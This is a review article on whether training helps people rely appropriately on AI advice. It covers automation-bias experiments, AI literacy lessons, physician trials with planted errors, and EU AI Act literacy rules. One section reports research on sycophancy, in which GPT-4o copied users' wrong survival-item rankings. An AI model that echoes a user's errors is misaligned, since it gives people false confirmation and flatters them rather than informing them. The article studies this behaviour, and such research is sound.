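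In an earlier experiment in the same simulator, students instead received wrong diagnoses during training. Bahner and colleagues report that these students later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only been warned, but did not look more often for faults the aid might have missed. In a later experiment, 45 people trained for three and a half hours on a simulated plant and were tested a week afterwards. Those who had trained with an aid that missed faults were very likely to accept a wrong diagnosis.

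These experiments are small enough that they could easily have missed a moderate effect on wrong diagnoses. The 18% in the 2008 experiment, for example, is two people out of eleven. But in all of them, people learned to guard against the kind of failure they had experienced, not against failure in general. Training for an AI that reads scans would therefore have to include both missed tumours and false alarms.

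Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found in *Misuse of automation* that an aid's failures changed people's behaviour more than its correct recommendations did. Similarly, Vafa and colleagues found that people revise their beliefs about a language model more after a wrong answer than after a correct one. A few mistakes may therefore be enough for training, and too many may teach people to reject good advice.

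### Debugging exercises with hotel reviews

The engineering students could read the spacecraft's true state from its instruments. *To Err Is AI!* tested practice on a task with no such check, telling fake hotel reviews from genuine ones. In Lai and Tan's earlier experiment, people without help did little better than chance at this task.

The researchers recruited 324 people online and analysed results from the 234 who passed every attention check. Participants judged ten reviews, worked through eight more, then judged another ten. In both sets of ten, they answered alone first, then saw the AI's answer, with the ten words that most influenced it highlighted, and could change their own answer. The AI was right on eight of the ten reviews in each set. Everyone had written guidelines on how to spot fake reviews.

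For three of the four groups, the middle eight reviews were debugging exercises, in which people looked for faults in the AI's output. They decided whether its answer was right and corrected highlights that seemed to point the wrong way. They then learned whether the answer was right and which highlights they should have changed. The AI's answer was wrong in half of the exercises, and the highlights were unhelpful in half, so that people would learn not to depend on either.

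One group did the exercises in random order, another went from the AI at its best to the AI at its worst, and a third went from worst to best. The remaining 57 people formed a practice-only control group, which judged the same eight reviews without feedback.

| | All trained groups, before | All trained groups, after | Worst-first group, before | Worst-first group, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer right | 67% | 63% | 68% | 63% |
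| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 34% | 28% | 39% | 29% |
| Switched when the AI was right and they were wrong | 38% | 30% | 43% | 29% |
| Kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | 64% | 61% | 59% | 61% |

The exercises mostly led people to reject help they needed. In the worst-first group, the share of good corrections that people accepted fell by 14 points, while the share of their own right answers that they kept rose by only two. If the exercises had worked, people would have kept more of their own right answers without rejecting more of the AI's.

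The experiment is good evidence that the exercises did not help, but only weak evidence that they caused the decline. The change from the first ten reviews to the second ten did not differ significantly between the four groups, including the control group. Participants may simply have been tired, since the session took 51 minutes on average instead of the planned 30, and they found the exercises mentally demanding.

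The order of the exercises made no significant difference either. Among people who didn't agree with the AI every time, 14 in the best-first group matched or beat the AI on the last ten reviews, compared with nine in each of the other trained groups and 11 in the control group. The researchers advise against starting with an AI's weaknesses, but these numbers are too small to show whether they are right.

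### When practice contains too many mistakes

One possible reason for the lower reliance is that users took the exercises as a fair sample of the AI's accuracy. The AI was wrong on half of the exercises but on only a fifth of the reviews in the main task, so these users would have expected too many errors.

Participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy give this explanation little support. After the first ten reviews, the trained groups thought the AI had been right on 6.0 of them on average, and after the last ten, they thought it had been right on 5.9. Only the worst-first group's estimate changed much, falling from 6.0 to 5.6. The second estimate came ten reviews after the exercises, so people might have thought worse of the AI for a while and then returned to their earlier opinion, but they got no feedback during those reviews that would have changed their minds.

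The AI's true score was eight, so participants had underrated it from the start. A practice set that matched the AI's true error rate could have corrected their low estimate, but one in which half the answers were wrong could only confirm it.

Including too many AI mistakes in the practice exercises can also make a genuine warning sign look more useful than it is. Suppose a user learns from the exercises to be suspicious when the highlighted words do not fit the AI's answer. This mismatch occurs with 75% of the AI's wrong answers and 25% of its right ones. She decides to give the opposite answer whenever she sees a mismatch.

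| Out of 200 reviews | Practice, AI wrong on half | Main task, AI wrong on a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong, sign present | 75 | 30 |
| AI right, sign present | 25 | 40 |
| She is right if she always follows the AI | 100 | 160 |
| She is right if she reverses it at the sign | 150 | 150 |

Her rule raises her accuracy from 50% to 75% in practice but lowers it from 80% to 75% in the main task. The sign appears in the same share of the AI's errors in both, but the AI makes far fewer errors in the main task. When she sees the sign, the AI is wrong 75% of the time in practice but only 43% of the time in the main task.

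She can correct for this if she knows the AI's real error rate:

real odds of an error = practice odds × (real ratio of wrong to right answers ÷ practice ratio).

In the example, the odds that the AI is wrong when the sign appears are 75 to 25, or 3, in practice. The overall ratio of wrong to right answers is 1 in practice and 0.25 in the main task, so the odds in the main task are 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, a probability of 43%. A simpler way to get this result is to count every right answer in the practice set four times. Reversing the AI's answer helps only if the AI was wrong in more than 80% of the practice cases with the sign.

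The correction assumes that the sign appears among right answers as often in real use as in practice, and likewise among wrong answers. It also requires the AI's error rate in real use, which users cannot learn from the practice set, so the tutorial has to include it. For instance, the designers could explain that they chose the practice answers so that half are wrong, but that about one in five will be wrong in real use. Participants in the debugging study did not have this rate because the researchers wanted to imitate situations in which nobody knows how accurate the AI is.

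Including extra mistakes makes sense because a representative set of eight reviews would contain only one or two, and usually none if the AI were wrong 2% of the time. The spacecraft experiment could include mistakes without misleading students much about how often the aid failed, because it failed on two of ten faults in training and three of fourteen in the test.

### Encouraging distrust

Some designers might accept lower trust if it makes people more alert. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested whether asking people to distrust AI advice improves their decisions. Their 131 participants either sorted abstract shapes by a rule they had to work out, or told real photographs from AI-generated images. Each person did the task alone in one session and with invented AI advice in another.

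Before the second session, everyone learned that the AI was very good but could make errors. Half also read that some errors might be obvious to a person, that human intuition was a useful guide to the rest, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. The AI's advice was right about 90% of the time at first, but its accuracy fell to 75%, 60% and 45% over three blocks of 24 images before returning to 90%.

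People who had read the instruction to distrust the AI accepted 44.2% of its wrong advice and 85.1% of its right advice, compared with 46.0% and 85.9% for those who had not. These figures imply that 79.2% of final answers were right with the instruction and 79.4% without it, while always following the AI would have given 79.7%. Peters and Scharlau also compared each person's results with and without advice. They found that the group given the instruction gained less from right advice, and found only weak evidence that wrong advice hurt this group less. The instruction showed a benefit in one of four versions of the experiment.

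The drop in accuracy also exposed participants to more of the AI's mistakes. They noticed the drop, and their trust fell and did not recover. They performed no better in the last phase than in the first, although the researchers had expected people who had seen more mistakes to become better at rejecting them. The design may explain this. The computer chose at random which advice would be wrong, so the mistakes had no pattern to learn, and suspicious users could rely only on their own view of the picture.

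Peters and Scharlau compare their instruction to the disclaimers on chatbots, which they suspect do little. They also mention an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which a disclaimer that stayed on the screen throughout did reduce over-reliance. A reminder at the moment of decision may therefore work better than one people read beforehand. But in Skitka's experiment, adding "Verify" to every message had no effect, so repetition alone is not enough.

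### When practice contains no mistakes

A practice set can also make an AI seem more accurate than it is. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast X-ray looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed was from an AI. The first ten mammograms were a training set in which every suggestion was correct, but 12 of the next 40 suggestions were wrong.

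Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy also fell in the two more experienced groups, as Sánchez (2026) recounts in *Augmentation or erosion?*

Ten correct suggestions in a row would have misled even a careful statistician. An AI that is wrong 26% of the time gets ten cases in a row right only about once in 20 attempts, so by the usual statistical standard, a run of ten rules out any higher error rate. But the AI was wrong on 30% of the next 40 mammograms.

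But nobody knows how much of the drop in accuracy came from the error-free start, because every radiologist began that way. The training may have made the AI look infallible, or inexperienced readers might have deferred to any AI. Wrong advice has misled radiologists in other experiments. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports one in which the typical reader's sensitivity, the share of cancers detected, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. The readers also spent less time looking at those images. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), false alarms reduced the share of scans rated as unremarkable from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers, but did not change it among very experienced readers.

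The spacecraft experiment is better evidence that an error-free start does harm, because the two groups differed only in whether the aid failed during training. But watching for faults that an aid has not reported is a different task from grading an X-ray with a suggestion beside it. Researchers could measure the effect in radiology by randomly assigning readers to training cases in which either none or three in ten of the AI's suggestions are wrong, then giving everyone the same later cases. They would also have to tell readers which suggestions had been wrong, because a reader who accepts a wrong suggestion and never finds out learns the same thing as one who saw only correct suggestions.

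## General lessons on how AI works and fails

Unlike a simple warning, an AI literacy lesson explains why AI makes mistakes. It usually covers AI in general or a broad type such as language models, the systems behind chatbots. It might explain that a language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text, so it can state a falsehood as fluently as a fact. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) uses "AI literacy" to mean users' knowledge of AI systems and their ability to use them effectively and responsibly.

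General lessons are practical because an organisation can teach the same ones to people who use many different systems. They also don't go out of date every time a developer updates a model, as a list of one model's weak subjects can.

A user can't work out which answers to doubt just from knowing that language models invent facts. Suppose 10 of a model's 100 answers are wrong. If a general lesson leads her to reject 20 answers and she can't tell good from bad, she will on average reject 18 good answers and two bad ones. If she looks up 20 answers instead, she will still find about two errors, but she will keep the other 18 answers and lose only time. A general lesson is therefore more likely to help if it leads people to check answers instead of rejecting them.

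### Short texts

People who know more about AI seem to rely on it differently. Puppart and Aru cite Horowitz and Kahn (2023), who found less over-reliance and under-reliance among people with more background knowledge of AI. They also cite Jacobs and colleagues (2021), who found that clinicians who described themselves as "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times more likely to choose a treatment that matched the AI's recommendation than those who were "extremely familiar" with it. Neither result shows that a lesson would have the same effect, because people who have learned about AI may also differ from others in education, confidence or general scepticism.

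Two earlier experiments did find benefits from short texts. Chiang and Yin studied literacy lessons for the public in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (2022). Puppart and Aru report that a year earlier, Chiang and Yin had found that a short text reduced over-reliance by warning people that an AI performs worse on data unlike its training data. This warning is more specific than most literacy lessons because it tells people when to be suspicious of the AI. Morrill and Noetel (2023) found that a more general text, which took five minutes to read, reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. The fall in both is encouraging because lower trust alone wouldn't reduce under-reliance.

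Puppart and Aru did not find this double benefit. In October 2024 they recruited Estonian students in their last year of school and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group read a text that explained how ChatGPT works, showed its limitations with screenshots of real errors, and gave advice on writing prompts and using the answers. The other read only the text's general introduction. The researchers excluded six students who rushed. That left 19 in the full-text group, who read for 4.3 minutes on average, and 17 in the introduction group, who read for 0.9 minutes.

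Each student then worked on eight puzzles from a maths competition for seventh and eighth graders. Every puzzle came with an answer from the older model GPT-4o, and four of the eight answers were wrong. In one wrong answer, GPT-4o calculated that an object weighed −200 grams and then named the wrong object as the heaviest. Of the 36 students, 19 accepted this answer.

| | Full lesson | Introduction only | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
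|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong advice | 48.7% | 55.9% | −7.2 points (−27 to +13) |
| Rejected right advice | 36.8% | 19.1% | +17.7 points (+2 to +33) |

The increase in under-reliance is statistically significant (p = 0.025). The fall in over-reliance is not, but that is weak evidence that the lesson had no effect on it. The confidence interval, calculated from the paper's averages and standard deviations, runs from cutting over-reliance roughly in half to raising it by 13 points. With so few students, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a reduction in over-reliance only if the true reduction was about 28 points. Detecting a true reduction of seven points equally reliably would take about 250 students in each group. The paper's p-value for over-reliance, 0.236, appears to be one-sided, and the usual two-sided value would be about 0.47.

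General distrust of ChatGPT is a plausible explanation for the rise in under-reliance among students who read the lesson. They accepted about 56% of all the advice, compared with 68% in the other group. Puppart and Aru doubt this explanation because general distrust should have reduced over-reliance as well. But over-reliance did fall in their sample, and the confidence interval includes a fall as large as the rise in under-reliance. Students who read the lesson were also worse at telling good advice from bad, accepting right answers 14 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with 25 points in the other group.

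The researchers' exclusions may have affected the comparison. They excluded five of the six students for reading the full lesson in under 30 seconds, a rule that could only remove people from the group that received that lesson. That group lost its least careful readers, and careful students may be more willing to set ChatGPT's answer aside and work a puzzle out for themselves.

The design also penalized careful students. A student who declined ChatGPT's answer, even just to check it, could then choose only from the four other options, and so was certain to be wrong if ChatGPT was right. In ordinary use, a student could solve the puzzle, see that the answers matched and accept the advice. The experiment may therefore exaggerate the harm that suspicion does.

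When the advice was wrong, rejecting it did not help much either. Students rejected wrong advice 69 times and then chose the right answer in 22 of those cases (32%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Even if the lesson had eliminated over-reliance, they would probably still have got most of these puzzles wrong. This result bears on the fifth premise in the argument for training, that the user has a better alternative to following the AI.

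Puppart and Aru suggest that students accept wrong answers partly because they think too quickly. Students who took longer to decide were less likely to accept wrong advice but also more likely to reject right advice, so taking longer was not clearly linked to better judgement. The lesson did not change how long students took, about a minute and a half per puzzle in both groups.

### A workshop with practice

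A longer lesson with exercises had more promising results. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) ran a two-hour workshop at a French middle school for pupils aged about 13 to 15. It covered how language models produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong or incomplete. The pupils discussed common faults in AI answers, then practised in small groups. For each exercise, they received a goal and a prompt, predicted whether the prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary.

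Two days later, these pupils and others who had not attended the workshop solved six science problems with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini, a small model that is now old. The workshop had not used these problems or others like them. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, which pupils could use or replace. Three of the prompts contained everything the chatbot needed and three left out important information, but the researchers did not tell the pupils this.

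| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

Every difference in the table is statistically significant except the one for complete prompts. But the workshop's effect did not differ significantly between complete and incomplete prompts (p = 0.228), so the pupils may have become more reluctant to accept any suggested prompt, without getting better at recognising the bad ones.

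The result for follow-up questions is more encouraging, because a pupil who asks one loses nothing if the first answer was good. In the workshop group, pupils who asked follow-up questions after accepting an incomplete prompt scored about five points out of 20 higher on their final answers. There was no such link in the other group. Workshop pupils may have asked more useful questions, but Clerc and colleagues could not check because they did not collect the conversations, to protect the pupils' privacy.

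The lack of transcripts also limits what the study can show about pupils' judgement. After each answer, pupils rated whether it was correct. Those who had attended the workshop distinguished more sharply between answers to complete and incomplete prompts (p = 0.012). The researchers had confirmed separately that incomplete prompts tended to produce poor answers, so this is reasonable evidence that these pupils were better at anticipating errors. But the evidence is indirect, because the researchers compared each rating with the type of prompt and not with the answer the pupil had received.

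A larger problem is that the school's timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, so the groups could have differed from the start. They gave similar answers to a questionnaire about AI beforehand, but the researchers did not measure their ability in science. The analysis also did not account for pupils in the same class sharing teachers and lessons, so its p-values are probably too low. This matters most for the final scores, where p was 0.040, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

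Absences could also have favoured the workshop. Of the 162 pupils who started the study, 27 attended the workshop but missed the test, and another 19 did not finish all six problems. This left 76 pupils in the workshop group and 40 in the other. The 27 absent pupils made up roughly a quarter of the workshop group. If they were weaker or less motivated, the remaining pupils would have scored higher on average even without any teaching. The other group had no activity in place of the workshop, so some of the benefit could have come from the workshop group's two extra hours of practice with a chatbot.

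### What people report learning

Pupils' own reports about AI had essentially no correlation with their final scores (r = 0.01), and the workshop barely changed those reports. In the Estonian experiment, by contrast, students who read the full lesson reported learning more about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, but they were no better at deciding when to accept its answers. They did not report learning significantly more about its limitations, although much of the text covered them. Puppart and Aru suggest that the students may already have known these limitations.

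Questionnaires alone are poor evidence that a literacy lesson works. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested LLMimic, an exercise in which people act out the training of a language model. The 141 people who did it rated their AI literacy at 55.2 on average, compared with 51.4 for the 133 people in a control group. Trust in AI fell by about 0.4 points in both groups, perhaps because the materials for both discussed AI's limitations. Neither measure tests whether people became better at rejecting wrong answers.

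How a lesson portrays AI can also change people's beliefs. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), 470 people watched either no video or a short one that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Those who saw the companion video believed more strongly that the models have mental capacities such as intentions and memory. A follow-up with 604 people found the same, but the videos' effects on reliance were less straightforward.

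### Teaching people to ask differently

Advice on prompting can improve the answers users receive, so it can help even if they never get better at spotting errors. One reason to teach it is sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the user. If a user tells the AI her mistaken view and it repeats the mistake, she may take its agreement as an independent second opinion.

Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, tested a lesson on this problem with 60 adults who had little experience of chatbots. In each of four imaginary survival situations, participants ranked items alone, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o and then submitted a final version. The researchers compared these rankings with experts' rankings. Participants' first attempts averaged about two wrong items, and the AI tended to copy them. For every four extra wrong items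 in a user's ranking, the AI's recommendation contained about one more wrong item.

In the lesson after the second task, everyone watched a video about AI in general, which also mentioned sycophancy. Then 28 people watched a second video with five tips on writing clear prompts. The other 32 learned more about sycophancy and got five tips for avoiding it, including leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt, asking the AI for criticism and asking for evidence.

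After the lesson on sycophancy, the AI was less likely to put a user's wrong item in the same position as the user had, with odds about three-quarters lower than in the group given general tips. But it mostly moved the wrong items elsewhere in the ranking instead of leaving them out. It repeated just as large a share of them overall (p = 0.712), and users' final rankings were no more accurate.

Even the improvement in position is uncertain. Before the lesson, on a related measure, the AI's order for the wrong items already matched users' order more closely in the sycophancy group, so part of the later fall in that match may have been a return to normal. Everyone also saw the general video, so the experiment compares two kinds of prompting advice and can't show whether a general AI literacy lesson is better than no lesson.

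Users who form their own opinion before they see the AI's answer have something to compare it with. They lose some of this benefit if they put that opinion in the prompt, because the AI may copy it.

### Physicians with 20 hours of training

A short text or video may not teach people enough. Researchers at Lahore University of Management Sciences in Pakistan studied physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

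*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial from June to August 2025 in which 44 AI-trained physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the recommendations unchanged, and the other half received versions in which the researchers had planted errors in three cases. Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from scored the diagnoses, the supporting and opposing evidence, and the proposed next steps.

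Physicians with unchanged advice scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those whose advice contained errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages cover all six cases, so if the errors did not lower scores in the three cases with sound advice, they lowered scores in the other three by an average of about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

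The trial shows that physicians remain vulnerable to bad advice after 20 hours of training. It does not show that the training was useless, because physicians without it might have lost even more. If "loss" means the average score with sound advice minus the average score with flawed advice, then

protection from training = loss among untrained physicians − loss among trained physicians.

The trial measured only how much trained physicians lost when given flawed advice, which was about 14 points. The course prevented 11 points of harm if untrained physicians would have lost 25, but none if they would also have lost 14. The trial also had no group that worked without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether physicians given flawed advice did worse than they would have with no AI.

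An earlier trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, included such a group. Between December 2024 and May 2025, the researchers trained 60 physicians and then randomly gave half of them access to a language model. Among the 58 who finished, those with the model scored 71.4% and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. Both groups spent about ten minutes on each case.

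The difference is large, but it measures the effect of access to the model. Everyone had taken the course, so the comparison could not show whether the course helped. Even so, the paper concludes that its results underscore "the critical need for AI education". A statement from LUMS also presents the trial as a sign that access is not enough and that training in critical evaluation is essential. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* more cautiously suggests that benefits may be stronger when people combine the model with literacy training.

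Comparing the trial in Pakistan with an American one cannot show whether the course caused the better result in Pakistan. In the American trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning. The two trials also differed in the model and in the country where the physicians worked, and any of their many differences could explain the results.

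The Pakistani trial suggests what training could still improve. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, so even after the course they lost part of the model's benefit. According to LUMS, however, physicians did better than the model in 31% of cases. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, who led the study, says these cases involved warning signs and contextual details that the model seemed to have missed. A physician who knew this would have a reason to override the model in some cases and follow it in others. A general course may not teach such failure patterns, because they are specific to one system.

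To measure the effect of the course itself, researchers would have to randomly assign physicians to take it before or after the test, then give some physicians in each group flawed advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the June 2026 trial of accuracy figures and case ratings, also enrolled only trained physicians.

### What European law requires

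The European Union's AI Act makes AI literacy a legal duty for companies that supply AI systems ("providers") and organisations that use them ("deployers"). The duty took effect on 2 February 2025 and covers systems at every level of risk. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms.

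The EU has since weakened this duty. Article 4 originally required organisations to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff and others who operate AI on their behalf. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the wording from 27 July 2026. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", according to the text quoted in *AI literacy*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that they do not have to guarantee that each person reaches a particular level.

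*Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, describes this as a change from a duty of result to a duty of effort. That slightly overstates the change, because the original wording, "to their best extent", already stopped short of a guarantee. But according to the guide, authorities now assess the measures an organisation takes, not the level of literacy its staff achieve. National authorities could begin enforcing the duty on 2 August 2026 and can impose penalties, according to European Commission guidance quoted by 9am.works.

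Article 4 does not require evidence that training works. Even before the amendment, the European Commission's *AI literacy questions and answers* stated that organisations did not have to measure what their employees know about AI. Such a test would reveal little about reliance anyway, because someone can explain how a language model works and still accept its wrong answers. An employer who gave staff a text like the Estonian one and kept a record of it could plausibly claim to have taken a measure, even though the Estonian text made students reject more good advice.

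The Act has stricter rules for high-risk systems, such as those employers use in recruitment. Article 26 requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that overseers can stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the systems. None of the 11 changes in the guide alters these two duties, but the EU has postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws.

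"Necessary competence" sets a higher standard than support for AI literacy, but the Act does not specify a test for it or require deployers to show that trained overseers catch more errors than untrained ones. A deployer could gather this evidence as the Lahore trial did, by giving overseers cases with known answers, planting errors in some of the AI's advice and recording which errors they accept. Comparing trained overseers with those who had not yet taken the training would show whether the training had made a difference.

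## Training compared with learning through use

People also learn about an AI by using it. A radiologist who never took a tutorial may notice after a few months that her AI program tends to miss small tumours. Training is worth the time only if it teaches her something she would not have noticed on her own or prevents serious mistakes while she is still learning.

Researchers can compare trained users with several kinds of untrained group, and each comparison answers a different question.

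| What the untrained group does | Question the comparison answers |
|---|---|
| Starts work with no information about the AI | Are trained users better on their first cases? |
| Uses the AI without finding out the correct answers | Does training teach what people can't learn without feedback? |
| Uses the AI and sees the correct answer after each case | Does training teach more than experience does, or teach it sooner? |
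| Practises the task for as long as the training lasts, without lessons about the AI | Do the lessons help, or only the practice? |

The last row is the practice-only control. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a study of people learning to diagnose cancer with AI, argues that practicing the task can help people use an AI, because learners who understand the task better can also judge the AI's predictions better.

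### Comparison groups in published studies

Few training studies have had a practice-only control, and some had no untrained group at all.

| Study | Comparison group | Closest type |
|---|---|---|
| Mozannar and colleagues, 2021 | Used the AI with no teaching; another group studied examples chosen by LIME | No information; similar practice |
| Mozannar and colleagues, 2023, road images | Read only the human-AI card; another group practised without the rules | Little information; similar practice |
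| Bahner and colleagues | Practised with an aid that never failed | Equal practice |
| *To Err Is AI!* | Judged the same practice reviews without feedback | Equal practice, but no feedback |
| Puppart and Aru | Read a short introduction | Little information |
| Clerc and colleagues | Had no activity in place of the workshop | No information |
| Stringham and colleagues | None | – |
| Trials of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan | None, since every physician took the course | – |

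Most of the tests also had 20 cases or fewer and took place soon after training, so they can't show whether untrained users would have caught up later.

Research on AI advice in general has the same gap. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined 74 studies of people working with AI. The typical study had one session with no practice or feedback, and the median number of cases was 30. Ten studies gave feedback in at least one condition, but only three of those reported how people's use of the AI changed over time. None randomly assigned people to work with or without feedback.

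Berger and colleagues compared the performance of each human-AI team with that of the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. On this measure, teams did 0.34 standard deviations better in studies with feedback than in studies without it (95% credible interval −0.01 to 0.69). The estimate is uncertain, and other differences between the studies could explain the result.

### What untrained users learn

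Without feedback, people may learn almost nothing about an AI's accuracy. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with a language model. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. People who saw the correct answer after each conversation later followed an always-right model's advice 67% of the time and an always-wrong model's advice 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the two models were about equally persuasive. Reliance started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes.

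How much feedback people get at work depends on the job. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) points out that users can often check an AI's answer by running its code or looking up the facts it cites. But a radiologist may not find out for years, or ever, that she missed a tumour.

Ordinary experience at work may teach people little about using AI advice. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) describes an experiment in which AI advice made clinicians less accurate. Accuracy fell by 9 percentage points among the 78 who had used a decision-support tool in their practice and by 12 points among the 181 who had not. This small difference may not be due to experience, since the groups could have differed in other ways.

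People can learn quickly when they get prompt feedback. In *Learning to Trust*, 200 people judged whether an AI's answer was right from its confidence alone. When high confidence was a sign of a right answer, their accuracy rose from 62% in the first ten trials to 86% in the last ten of 50. These untrained users were still below the 97% that someone who knew the best rule from the start would have reached. When the relationship between confidence and correctness was reversed, accuracy rose from 42% to 69%, and 44% of people failed to learn the pattern.

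Bansal and colleagues tested how the AI's error boundary affects this kind of learning. Crowd workers decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Accepting Marvin's answer earned them 4 cents if it was right and cost them 16 cents if it was wrong. They could also press a button that gave the correct answer but earned nothing. The researchers had labelled the objects by an arbitrary rule that they did not expect workers to learn, so workers had to learn when Marvin was wrong to score well.

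Learning through use can be slow even when an AI's errors follow a simple pattern. One worker used an AI called Marvin that was wrong about every small circle. She soon learned to reject its answers on small red circles, but kept accepting them on small blue ones. She then learned about the blue ones, made another mistake on a red one, and finally rejected its answers on all small circles. Most of her mistakes came in the first 45 rounds, whereas the median study has only 30 cases.

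Workers earned less when the error boundary combined two patterns, such as "red squares or small circles", than when it had only one. They also tended to earn less when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible patterns to consider.

Random errors made learning even harder. When Marvin was wrong on 70% or 85% of one group of objects and right on all the others, workers' choices improved steadily. When it was wrong on 85% of the group and also on 15% of the other objects, only about half of the workers made the right choice, even late in the task. The payments may partly explain this. Outside the group, accepting Marvin's answer earned an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, compared with 4 cents without the random errors, so workers lost little by never trusting it.

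Bansal and colleagues also excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to filter out careless ones. The exclusion may have removed people who tried to learn the pattern and failed, which would make unaided learning look easier than it is.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) found a similar problem with unreliable explanations. People predicted an AI's decisions from its explanations and got feedback on 20 practice cases. When the explanations were always correct, people did better than chance by the seventh case. When 85% or fewer were correct, they stayed near chance throughout.

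Clear patterns in an AI's errors are the easiest to teach, but users are also the most likely to discover them on their own. In the 2021 experiment by Mozannar and colleagues, for example, an untrained group with feedback might also have learned many of the topics on which the simulated AI failed. Training probably adds more when the pattern is complicated or the AI also makes scattered errors, if someone can still describe the pattern accurately.

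### Feedback, practice and hints in one task

In *Adapting to the algorithm*, Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022) tested three ways of helping people decide when to use an algorithm. In the main task, students judged whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right. They were right on about 95% of easy images but little more than half of hard ones. The algorithm was right on 70% of each, and the researchers told all the students this. The best strategy, ignoring the algorithm on easy images and following it on hard ones, would have given about 82.5% accuracy overall.

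In the first experiment, the algorithm's advice appeared automatically with images of dots or mammograms. Students mostly resisted wrong advice on easy images and used the advice on hard ones. They were still right on only about 60% of the hard images that came with advice, because they sometimes overruled it.

In the second experiment, 162 students had to press a key and wait one second to see the algorithm's answer. Before the test, half practised on 80 easy images and the rest on 80 easy and 80 hard ones. During practice, they saw the correct answers but not the algorithm's answers. The test had six blocks of 80 images. After each block, half the students in each practice group saw a summary of their own accuracy on easy and hard images.

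The third experiment, with 65 students, tested the effect of a hint. All the students practised on both easy and hard images and got summaries that also showed the algorithm's accuracy. One group was also told that they could get 70% of the hard images right by using the algorithm on them. After each block, these students saw how much better or worse they would have done with this strategy.

| Help tested | Images counted | Requests with it | Requests without it |
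|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on hard images | Hard | 40% | 30% |
| Summary feedback | All | about 21% | about 23% |
| Hint | Hard | 56% | 47% |

Liang and colleagues do not rank practice, summary feedback and the hint, but only practice had a clear overall effect. It increased requests on hard images without increasing them on easy ones (p = 0.004 for this difference). Summary feedback had no overall effect (p = 0.62), and the effect of the hint was not significant (p = 0.19). These results don't show whether feedback or the hint is better. The hint experiment was small, and its participants had already had the practice and fuller feedback, so there was less for the hint to improve.

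The effect of feedback seemed to depend on how students had practised. Among those who had practised only on easy images, students who saw summaries asked for the algorithm's answer on 15% of all images, compared with 24% for students who saw none. Liang and colleagues suggest that the students who saw summaries used them to follow their own progress instead of comparing themselves with the algorithm.

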